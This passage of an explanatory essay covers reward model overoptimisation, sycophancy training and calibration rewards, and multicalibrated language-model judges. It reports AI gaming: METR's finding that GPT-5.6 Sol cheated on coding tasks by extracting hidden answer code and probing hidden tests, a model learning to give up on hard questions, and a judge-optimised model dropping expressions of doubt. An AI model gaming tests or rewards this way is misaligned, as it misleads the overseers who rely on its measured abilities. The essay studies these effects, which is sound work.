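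About two thirds of the winners therefore come from a category that makes up 5% of the pool. The winners' mean overestimate is 0.675 × 2 = 1.35, more than 13 times the pool's mean.

The winners have an average score of 2.97 and an average true quality of 1.62. Selection still helps, since a randomly drawn answer averages 0, but a reward model without this error would have selected answers averaging 2.34. In the Atari example, noise alone inflated the highest estimate, and a second set of independent estimates could correct it. Here, the error is the same every time, so scoring the answers again wouldn't reveal it.

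### When more selection makes the answers worse

In this example, the true quality of the highest-scoring answer keeps rising as the program samples more answers, because the scores still rank answers correctly within each category. Suppose instead that scores in the overrated category have the same distribution as before but are unrelated to true quality. The highest-scoring answer's true quality then averages 1.15 with 16 samples, 0.83 with 64 and 0.15 with 1,024, while its score keeps rising.

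Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical pattern during training on human preferences, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then fall. The resulting answers may be long and confident without being more helpful.

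Random error alone can't easily explain such a decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. If both have a mean of 0 and X is also normal, the expected true quality of an answer with score x is

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

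This is the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend for project estimates. It makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but expected quality still always rises with the score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

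### A reward model in place of human raters

Measuring this decline with human raters would be expensive, because every point on the curve needs many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

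They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old model's probabilities for the answers that the new model writes. For choosing the best of n answers it has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.17 for n = 64. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score's gain R followed two different curves:

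$$\text{best of } n: \; R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \; R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, α controls the initial improvement and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small distances, because its slope grows without bound as d approaches zero.

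Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Making the proxy larger or training it on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so the divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

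A synthetic gold standard can't reveal errors it shares with the proxies. All the reward models in this experiment had the same GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may prevent the results from carrying over to real settings. They also note that the experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A labeller may pick an answer that only appears to do what was asked, and a language model tuned to such labels will learn to produce such answers.

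The decline doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic. The results also suggest that correcting one known bias doesn't make a proxy safe to optimise. Correcting for answer length during training changed the balance between distance and quality, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

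### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find an equally simple rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the original language model is at most

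$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound is the lower of two limits. First, a language model that may move only a distance K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average.

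The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many samples. But the benefit grows very slowly. If it is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they chose the number of samples at which the gold score peaked and examined how this peak score depended on M. A linear function of √(ln M) explained 97.0–99.2% of the variation when the labels followed the gold ranking exactly, and 94.7–96.3% when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well without noise and slightly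 better with it. The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the square root.

These results extend the 2022 curves and share their main weakness, which is that they rely on a synthetic gold standard. The gold model comes from the same Nemotron series as the reward model that did worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. They also averaged the gains over 128 test prompts, of which only 14 were tagged as mathematics and 8 as creative writing. This sample is too small to show whether gains peak much earlier on some topics than on others.

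### Distance penalties, ensembles and new comparisons

The most common remedy is to penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original language model. Training then maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original. As with process reward models, the best possible policy weights each of the original model's answers by e<sup>score/λ</sup>. The table shows the result in the first example, in which the reward model overrates 5% of answers by 2.

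| Penalty λ | Share from the overrated category | Mean overestimate | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.48 | 2.0 |

A strong penalty keeps the overestimate small but also prevents most of the improvement. The penalty depends only on how far the language model has moved, so it can't favour good answers over overrated ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score also depended only on this distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

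Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models whose scores developers combine. Suppose one of five models overrates a category by 2 and the other four score it correctly. The average score is then 0.4 too high, while the lowest score is correct. Developers can also apply an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the score when the models disagree, for example by subtracting one standard deviation of the five scores from the average. The standard deviation here is 0.8, so the combined score is 0.4 too low and selection no longer favours the category.

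If all five models overrate the category by 2, the average and the lowest score are both 2 too high. The models also agree with each other, so the uncertainty penalty subtracts nothing. More generally, if each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would leave half the variance.

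Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same comparisons or start from the same pretrained network. If the labellers preferred confident answers to accurate ones, every reward model in the ensemble will learn that preference. Double DQN had a similar weakness, since its second network was an older copy of the first. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. That work includes a 2023 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't eliminate the problem. So agreement among reward models is weak evidence that a score is right, unless the models learned from different data.

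Penalties and ensembles give the reward models no new information. Developers can supply some by pausing from time to time to collect comparisons of the tuned model's current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, or about 1.39βd for four rounds, if α and β stay the same and distances add across rounds. An overrated category that has become common will be well represented in the new comparisons, much as ring positions were in KataGo's later training games.

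The new labels help only if the people or models supplying them can recognise the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) warns that a language model and its evaluator often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. For example, an evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the labellers can't tell the two proofs apart either, another round of comparisons will leave the scores unchanged.

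### Does agreeable training make a model overconfident?

Training rewards can also distort a language model's confidence in its own answers, which is a value estimate too. One suspected cause is rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, April 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty.

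Sahoo then compared three versions of the model on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Each version's confidence was the highest probability it gave to any option.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

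Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last rows would appear 38% of the time. Sahoo accepts that the result isn't statistically significant and suggests that longer training might have a larger effect. The original model seemed to resist the pressure, since it corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled before training.

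The small effect that remains is also easy to correct. Sahoo fitted a general rescaling of the four option probabilities on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. The agreeable version's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042, below the original model's corrected 0.060 and slightly above the trivia-trained version's 0.037.

The study doesn't prove that sycophancy training is harmless to calibration. It covers one model, and Sahoo doesn't describe any suggested answers in the MMLU questions. If the training inflated the model's confidence mainly when a user suggests an answer, a test without suggestions would miss the effect.

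### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also reward a language model for reporting its confidence accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) compares many such rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward depends on c and on whether the answer is right. The table gives the model's expected reward when its chance of being right is p and it reports c = p.

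| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward for c = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 2p² − p |

The correctness-only reward does not depend on the stated confidence c, so training on it does not push c toward p. The other three rewards are highest on average when c equals p, but only some of them also encourage right answers.

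If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt scores −0.21 on average under the Brier score alone. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so it is the better choice. Adding correctness to the reward raises the honest attempt's average to 0.09, which makes it the better choice. Doubling the weight of the Brier score in this sum lowers that average to −0.12, and deliberate failure is again better on any question where the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

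The experimental results were largely consistent with this reasoning. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while training on the plain mixture of correctness and Brier score left Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, well calibrated on BigMath, a collection of math problems. The trend was similar on other datasets and for two other small models, except for one model on DeepMath, another math collection, where many of its answers had an invalid format.

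Training Qwen 2.5 only on the Brier score, or only on a similar logarithmic score, left it with an accuracy of at most 0.03% on every dataset and difficulty level, while training only on correctness gave 95% on the easy BigMath problems. A model that always answers wrongly with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster in Brier's example who gives the same chance of rain every day.

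The doubled Brier score had very different effects across datasets. On BigMath it barely changed Qwen 2.5's accuracy, but on DeepMath accuracy fell almost to zero. On reading questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed two source texts at random, the model lost more on harder questions:

| Reading questions | Correctness only | Correctness plus double Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
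| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |

The pattern suggests that the model had learned to give up on questions it predicted it would get wrong. A developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed this.

A reward with the right incentives can still lower accuracy. The reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid is c for a right answer given with confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with 99% confidence scores about −3.6. Training with it also produced good calibration on BigMath, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% after correctness-only training and 51% with the plain mixture. The plain mixture therefore looks like the better choice in these tests, although the models had only a few billion parameters and larger ones may respond differently.

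### One model with three time horizons

Language models can also exploit the automatic scorers that measure their abilities. A scorer for a programming task may check whether the submitted code passes hidden tests, which is a proxy for whether the model can do the work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR bases the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same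 basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

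The model and its submissions are the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting detected cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, or too long, because any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as success.

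## Language-model judges that favour long, familiar or first-placed answers

LLM judges serve much the same purpose as reward models, but developers create them by writing a prompt rather than training a new network. Researchers have documented three of their biases particularly well: judges tend to favour the first answer in the prompt, longer answers, and answers by models from their own family. Testers can describe in advance which inputs each bias affects. That makes LLM judges a good subject for multicalibration, which corrects estimates for many overlapping categories of input at once.

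### How a judge produces a confidence

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it as a number. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), the judge takes a prompt and two answers and outputs its confidence that a person would prefer the first. This works even with judges available only through a company's interface.

The other method reads the probabilities inside the language model, which assigns one to every possible next word. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether a proposed answer was correct, with instructions to reply "True" or "False". They computed the confidence as

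$$\frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}.$$

Probabilities of 0.60 for "True" and 0.15 for "False" give a confidence of 0.8.

The first number predicts a human preference, and the second predicts a match with an answer key. Neither method ensures calibration. On three of the four question sets that Fedorova and colleagues used, the uncorrected confidences had Brier scores between 0.29 and 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 0.5.

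### Three biases as calibration gaps

People often prefer longer answers, so a judge that favours them is not necessarily wrong. Suppose people choose the first answer 60% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter, while the judge's confidence in it averages 75% and 25% respectively. The calibration gap is +15 points when the first answer is longer and −15 points when it is shorter. If the two categories are equally large, the overall gap is zero.

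Family bias appears as a positive gap when only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, and as a negative gap when only the second does.

Position needs a different treatment, because every comparison has a first answer. The CallM paper separates comparisons that present the two models' answers in alphabetical order of model name from those that reverse it. A judge that overrates the first answer will have a positive gap in both categories.

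These gaps measure disagreement with people, not its cause. A judge with a gap for long answers might be overrating confident claims or bullet points rather than length. Position can be tested directly by swapping the answers and checking whether the judge's confidence changes to match. Like the consistency checks on chess engines, this test needs no human labels.

### The definition of multicalibration

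Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. With S for the estimate, Y for the outcome and X for the input, it requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\ X \in C) = s \quad \text{for every category } C \text{ and every value } s.$$

Ordinary calibration is the special case in which one category contains every input. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model whose confidence is calibrated overall but too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. The paper also describes a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average gap in each category be zero, so an overestimate among a category's high scores can cancel an underestimate among its low ones.

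In practice, developers aim for an approximate version. Let d<sub>C</sub>(s) be the calibration gap among inputs in category C with estimate s. The condition is then

$$P(C) \sum_s P(S = s \mid C)\, d_C(s)^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every category } C.$$

The condition allows larger gaps for rarer categories because it includes the factor P(C), the category's share of all inputs. At α = 0.001, it allows a gap of about 4.5 percentage points at every score for a category with half the inputs, and about 32 points for one with 1% of them.

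Somebody also has to define the categories, because a collection of prompts lacks the ready-made columns, such as age and sex, that a table of loan applicants has. Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. They also had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt and used the answers as categories.

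### Correcting one category and score at a time

Categories can overlap, so correcting the scores of medical questions also changes the scores of some long questions. The standard algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time. It needs inputs with known outcomes, and it first rounds all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.

1. For every combination of a category and a score, multiply its share of all inputs by the square of its calibration gap.
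2. Pick the combination with the largest product.
3. Replace the score of its inputs with their success rate, rounded to the grid.
4. Repeat until every category meets the condition.

In the earlier example, 1,000 inputs all score 0.80, but the 900 ordinary ones succeed 84% of the time and the 100 rare ones 44%. The product of each group's share and its squared gap is 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.013 for the rare inputs and 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.0014 for the ordinary ones. If we ignore the rounding, the algorithm first lowers the rare inputs' scores to 0.44, which reduces the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.147. If α is small enough, it then raises the ordinary inputs' scores to 0.84, and the Brier score falls to 0.146.

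Every correction lowers the squared error for the same reason. Among inputs with score s and success rate u, the average squared error is

$$(s-u)^2 + u(1-u).$$

Replacing s with u removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the Brier score over all inputs falls by exactly the product the algorithm calculated. A later correction may disturb an earlier one in an overlapping category, but the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of estimates, because each correction lowers this score.

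The process must end because squared error can't fall below zero and the corrections can't become arbitrarily small. If a category exceeds α, its excess is spread over a limited number of scores, so correcting at least one of them still produces a sizeable improvement. Rounding undoes part of each improvement, but Detommaso and colleagues state that with a grid spacing of about α the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² corrections. That limit is 400 for α = 0.1 and 40,000 for α = 0.01.

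This reasoning applies to the data used for the corrections, but new inputs may behave differently, especially if a correction relied on few examples. With 20 inputs and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the algorithm may change a score that was already right. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by correcting together all of a category's inputs that score at or below a given value, or all those that score at or above it, which gives each correction more data.

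### How a missing category hides two errors

The algorithm can correct errors only in the categories it receives. Fedorova and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common inputs and α = 0.2.

| Input | True chance of success | Initial score | Corrected with two categories | Corrected with three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

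The algorithm starts with two categories, one with inputs 1 and 3 and the other with input 2 alone. Input 2's score is 0.9 too high, which gives a product of 0.9²/3 = 0.27. This exceeds α, so the algorithm changes input 2's score to 0. In the other category, input 1's score is 0.8 too low and input 3's is 0.2 too high. Their average gap is −0.3, which gives a product of 0.06, so the algorithm stops.

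A third category, containing only input 1, shows the full gap of −0.8. Its product is 0.21, just above α, so the algorithm raises the input's score to 1. The Brier score falls from 0.227 with two categories to 0.013 with three. A stricter α wouldn't make up for the missing category. With two categories and α = 0.05, the algorithm would change the scores of inputs 1 and 3 to their shared average of 0.5, which is wrong by 50 points for both.

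More categories can also make the result worse. In another example by Fedorova and colleagues, the true chances are 1, 0 and 0.6 and the initial scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With a single category containing inputs 1 and 2, the algorithm corrects both scores exactly. If the developer adds a category for all three inputs, the largest product belongs to inputs 1 and 3 together, and the algorithm changes both scores to 0.8, so all three inputs now have the same score. The score for input 1 is 0.2 too low and the score for input 2 is 0.8 too high, but these errors partly cancel, leaving an average gap of 0.3 and a product of 0.06. The product for all three inputs is 0.07. Both products are below α, again 0.2, so the algorithm stops with a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.13 when it used the single category. Each correction still lowered the error, but making the largest one first led to a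 worse final result.

### CaLLM, a multicalibrated judge

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to pairwise judges through a method called CaLLM. It leaves the judge unchanged and corrects only its confidence:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding.
2. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. MCGrad, a multicalibration program that searches its inputs for miscalibrated groups with decision trees, receives these numbers and the judge's confidence.
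4. MCGrad learns a correction from comparisons that people have already labelled.

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, to judge answers and produce the embeddings. The comparisons came from five datasets: PKU (73,900 comparisons), ArenaExpl (53,800), PPE (10,200), RewardBench (about 3,000) and MTBench (709). The researchers fitted each correction on four fifths of a dataset and tested it on the rest, never putting the same prompt in both parts.

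The experiments compared CaLLM with the judge's raw confidence and four existing remedies. BPC runs the judge on both orders and averages the results, and PORTIA interleaves parts of the two answers so that neither comes first. CalibraEval also runs the judge on both orders, but uses the results to learn a correction for position that preserves the ranking. LenControl models how length affects the judge's preference, then predicts the preference for answers of equal length.

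The test measure, multicalibration error, is calculated without bins. For each category, the tester sorts the comparisons by estimate and keeps a running total of outcome minus estimate, divided by the number of comparisons in the category. The error is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total. Suppose half of 100 comparisons have an estimate of 0.3 and a success rate of 40%, and the other half have an estimate of 0.8 and a success rate of 60%. Apart from chance fluctuations, the total rises to 0.05 and then falls to −0.05, so the error is 0.10.

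The tester divides this error by the variation expected from a perfectly calibrated judge and takes the highest result across the categories. In the example, the expected variation is 0.043, which gives a result of 2.3. With 10,000 comparisons, the same pattern would give 23, which is too large for chance to explain. The paper treats values above 4.71 as strong evidence of miscalibration. It also reports a percentage version, scaled by prevalence, which is better for comparing datasets of different sizes. These percentages aren't calibration gaps in percentage points.

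CaLLM reduced the percentage error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The other remedies reduced it by at most about 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 pairs of dataset and bias, and the three exceptions were on RewardBench and MTBench, the smallest datasets. PKU has no pair for family because it contains no answers from the judge's family. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 pairs.

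CaLLM learns from human preferences, while BPC and PORTIA only change how researchers query the judge. Some of CaLLM's advantage in the comparison could therefore come simply from having human labels.

Directly giving MCGrad each comparison's position, length and family categories lowered the error further in all 14 pairs. The error for length fell by about 32% on average and by almost half on PKU, while the gains for family were small. Without the named categories, two pairs had strong evidence of miscalibration, both for length on the two largest datasets, and with them no pair did.

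### Why correcting bias can improve accuracy

CaLLM also more often chose the answer that people preferred. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, and the average gain across the five datasets was 4.6 percentage points.

The correction can change accuracy only where it moves the judge's confidence across 50% and reverses its choice. Suppose this happens in 10% of comparisons, and the corrected judge's confidence in its new choices averages 70%. If that confidence is calibrated for the reversed choices, 70% of them are right, and the original choices were right in the other 30%. Accuracy therefore rises by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 4 percentage points. The paper proves a general version of this argument, which subtracts an allowance for imperfect calibration.

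Removing bias probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction that uses only the judge's confidence, raised accuracy by just 1 or 2 points on each dataset. CaLLM also uses the embeddings and thousands of human choices, so it can learn which answers people like, much as a reward model does.

### Which unnamed categories the correction protects

CaLLM had good results even when nobody named the categories. A theorem in the paper explains when to expect this. Apart from the small violations that approximate multicalibration allows, two products limit the gap that can remain in an unnamed category:

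- the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't reveal, multiplied by the part of category membership that they don't reveal
- the error that the embeddings reveal but the correction can't capture, multiplied by how poorly the correction can approximate the category

A product is small if either factor is small, so the correction can protect a category it can't identify, as long as it can detect the judge's errors another way. Naming a category makes the second factor in both products zero.

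On PKU, for example, decision trees of the kind MCGrad uses could identify the position category only half the time, no better than chance. CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%, and naming the categories reduced it only slightly further, to 2.6%. This makes sense because a judge that overrates the first-placed answer does so in both position categories, so a correction doesn't have to tell them apart.

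If the embeddings reveal neither the category nor the error, the correction can't help. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred. People prefer it every time in a category that makes up 10% of the comparisons, and 44.4% of the time in the others. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is 50 points too low in that category. The paper proves that no general guarantee can rule out such cases.

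The guarantee is also weaker for rare categories, because the limit on the remaining gap is calculated by dividing by the share of comparisons that are in the category and have a given level of confidence. Halving that share can double the limit.

The researchers also tested CaLLM on 1,000 categories that a program formed from the embeddings of prompts and answers, without labels or scores. CaLLM reduced the largest error among these categories by a median of about 52%, compared with 25% for the best alternative. Other methods try to find and describe such categories instead of only correcting the errors in them.

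### Categories based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues suspected that a language model's written reasoning would reveal errors that are hidden when questions are grouped by topic. They had Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and questions with short factual answers from TriviaQA and PopQA. They used embeddings to sort the questions by topic. A second model, Gemma4-31B, then answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt, corrected an earlier claim or treated at least two answers as plausible. Gemma4-31B was given the reasoning but not the correct answer.

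After correction by topic alone, computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% seemed well calibrated. Their confidence averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were correct. Dividing them by one of the ten questions changes the picture:

| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated several answers as plausible | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | +26 points |
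| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | −14 points |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | +1 point |

The groups are small, and Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration. The standard error for the 34 answers is about 9 points, so their true gap could be well below or above 26 points. The results on all four collections are better evidence that reasoning categories help in general. The next table gives Brier scores on questions not used in the corrections.

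| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| By score only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning categories to the topics reduced the Brier score by 11.3%, 15.0% and 12.4% on the first three collections and by 4.5% on PopQA. Correcting by reasoning category alone worked better than correcting by topic alone on the first three but was weaker on PopQA, where it left a root-mean-square gap of about 44 points in the worst topic, compared with 30 points after correction by topic.

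Most of these gains are possible without a large second model. Fedorova and colleagues also tried categories based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Combining these categories with the topics reduced the Brier score on MMLU from 0.127 to 0.118.

The reasoning only has to be statistically related to the errors, in a way that holds for new questions, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Corrections learned on one collection often worked poorly on another. A correction by topic and reasoning learned on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B is right 21% of the time, gave a Brier score of 0.269 on MMLU, where it is right 83% of the time. This was worse than the 0.233 for uncorrected scores. In the other eleven transfers, the correction was better than none but always worse than one fitted to the target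 collection.

### When a simpler correction does most of the work

Multicalibration needs more data than a single correction for all inputs, so developers need to know how much further it reduces error. Neither study started with a well-calibrated evaluator, so the closest evidence is the error that remains after a simpler correction. The table gives multicalibration errors for Muse-Glimmer-30B on the three largest datasets.

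| Dataset and bias | Raw judge | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with named categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, position | 12.3% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| PKU, length | 22.5% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| ArenaExpl, position | 16.1% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| ArenaExpl, length | 16.2% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ArenaExpl, family | 16.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| PPE, position | 15.0% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
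| PPE, length | 16.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| PPE, family | 15.0% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

Platt scaling removed between 57% and 76% of the position and family errors. On PPE, CaLLM without named categories barely improved on Platt scaling. The raw judge's position error also equals its family error on both ArenaExpl and PPE, which suggests that both figures mainly reflect an error common to all comparisons. If a judge is overconfident about everything, one correction can fix most of its overconfidence across categories.

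For length, however, Platt scaling removed only 17% of the error on PKU, 41% on ArenaExpl and 27% on PPE. Like any correction based only on the score, it can't lower the scores of long answers while raising those of short ones.

Multicalibration also adds little when data is scarce. On MTBench, the raw judge showed no strong evidence of miscalibration, and each test part held only about 140 comparisons. CaLLM reduced the length error slightly, from 16.2% to 13.5%, while Platt scaling raised it to 18.5% and a version of the step-by-step algorithm to 19.3%.

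In Fedorova and colleagues' study, correcting by score alone removed about 90% of the average squared calibration error within MMLU topics, and correcting by topic removed only a little more. But the average again hides large differences between topics. In the worst PopQA topic, the root-mean-square gap was still about 66 points after correction by score alone, and correcting by topic more than halved it. A sensible procedure is to correct by score first, then measure the gap in each category to see whether more is needed.

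### Human labels, and answers written to please the judge

A multicalibrated judge matches the judgements of the people who supplied the labels, including their mistakes. If voters give long answers too much credit, the corrected judge will too, and its measured length error will still be zero. Each PKU comparison records which answer is safer and which is more helpful, but the CaLLM experiments used only the helpfulness labels. RewardBench's labels come from manual checks of correctness, not votes. The researchers removed ties from the voting datasets, so the results don't show how the corrected judge behaves when people have no preference.

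The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that a developer has optimised against the corrected judge. After correction by topic, the scores for computer-security answers were calibrated only because the errors on 34 weak answers and 53 strong ones cancelled out. If training on this score led a language model to produce only weak answers, the calibration gap could grow from 1 point to 26.

Reasoning categories would detect this particular shift, but training could still exploit an error that no category covers, as in the overoptimisation of reward models. Training could also make the categories less reliable. Fedorova and colleagues never use their scores as a reward, but a developer who did would encourage the language model to leave expressions of doubt out of its reasoning, because reasoning without them would score higher. Neither study optimised answers against its corrected scores, so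 the size of these effects is unknown.

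## Searching for overestimated categories that no one has listed

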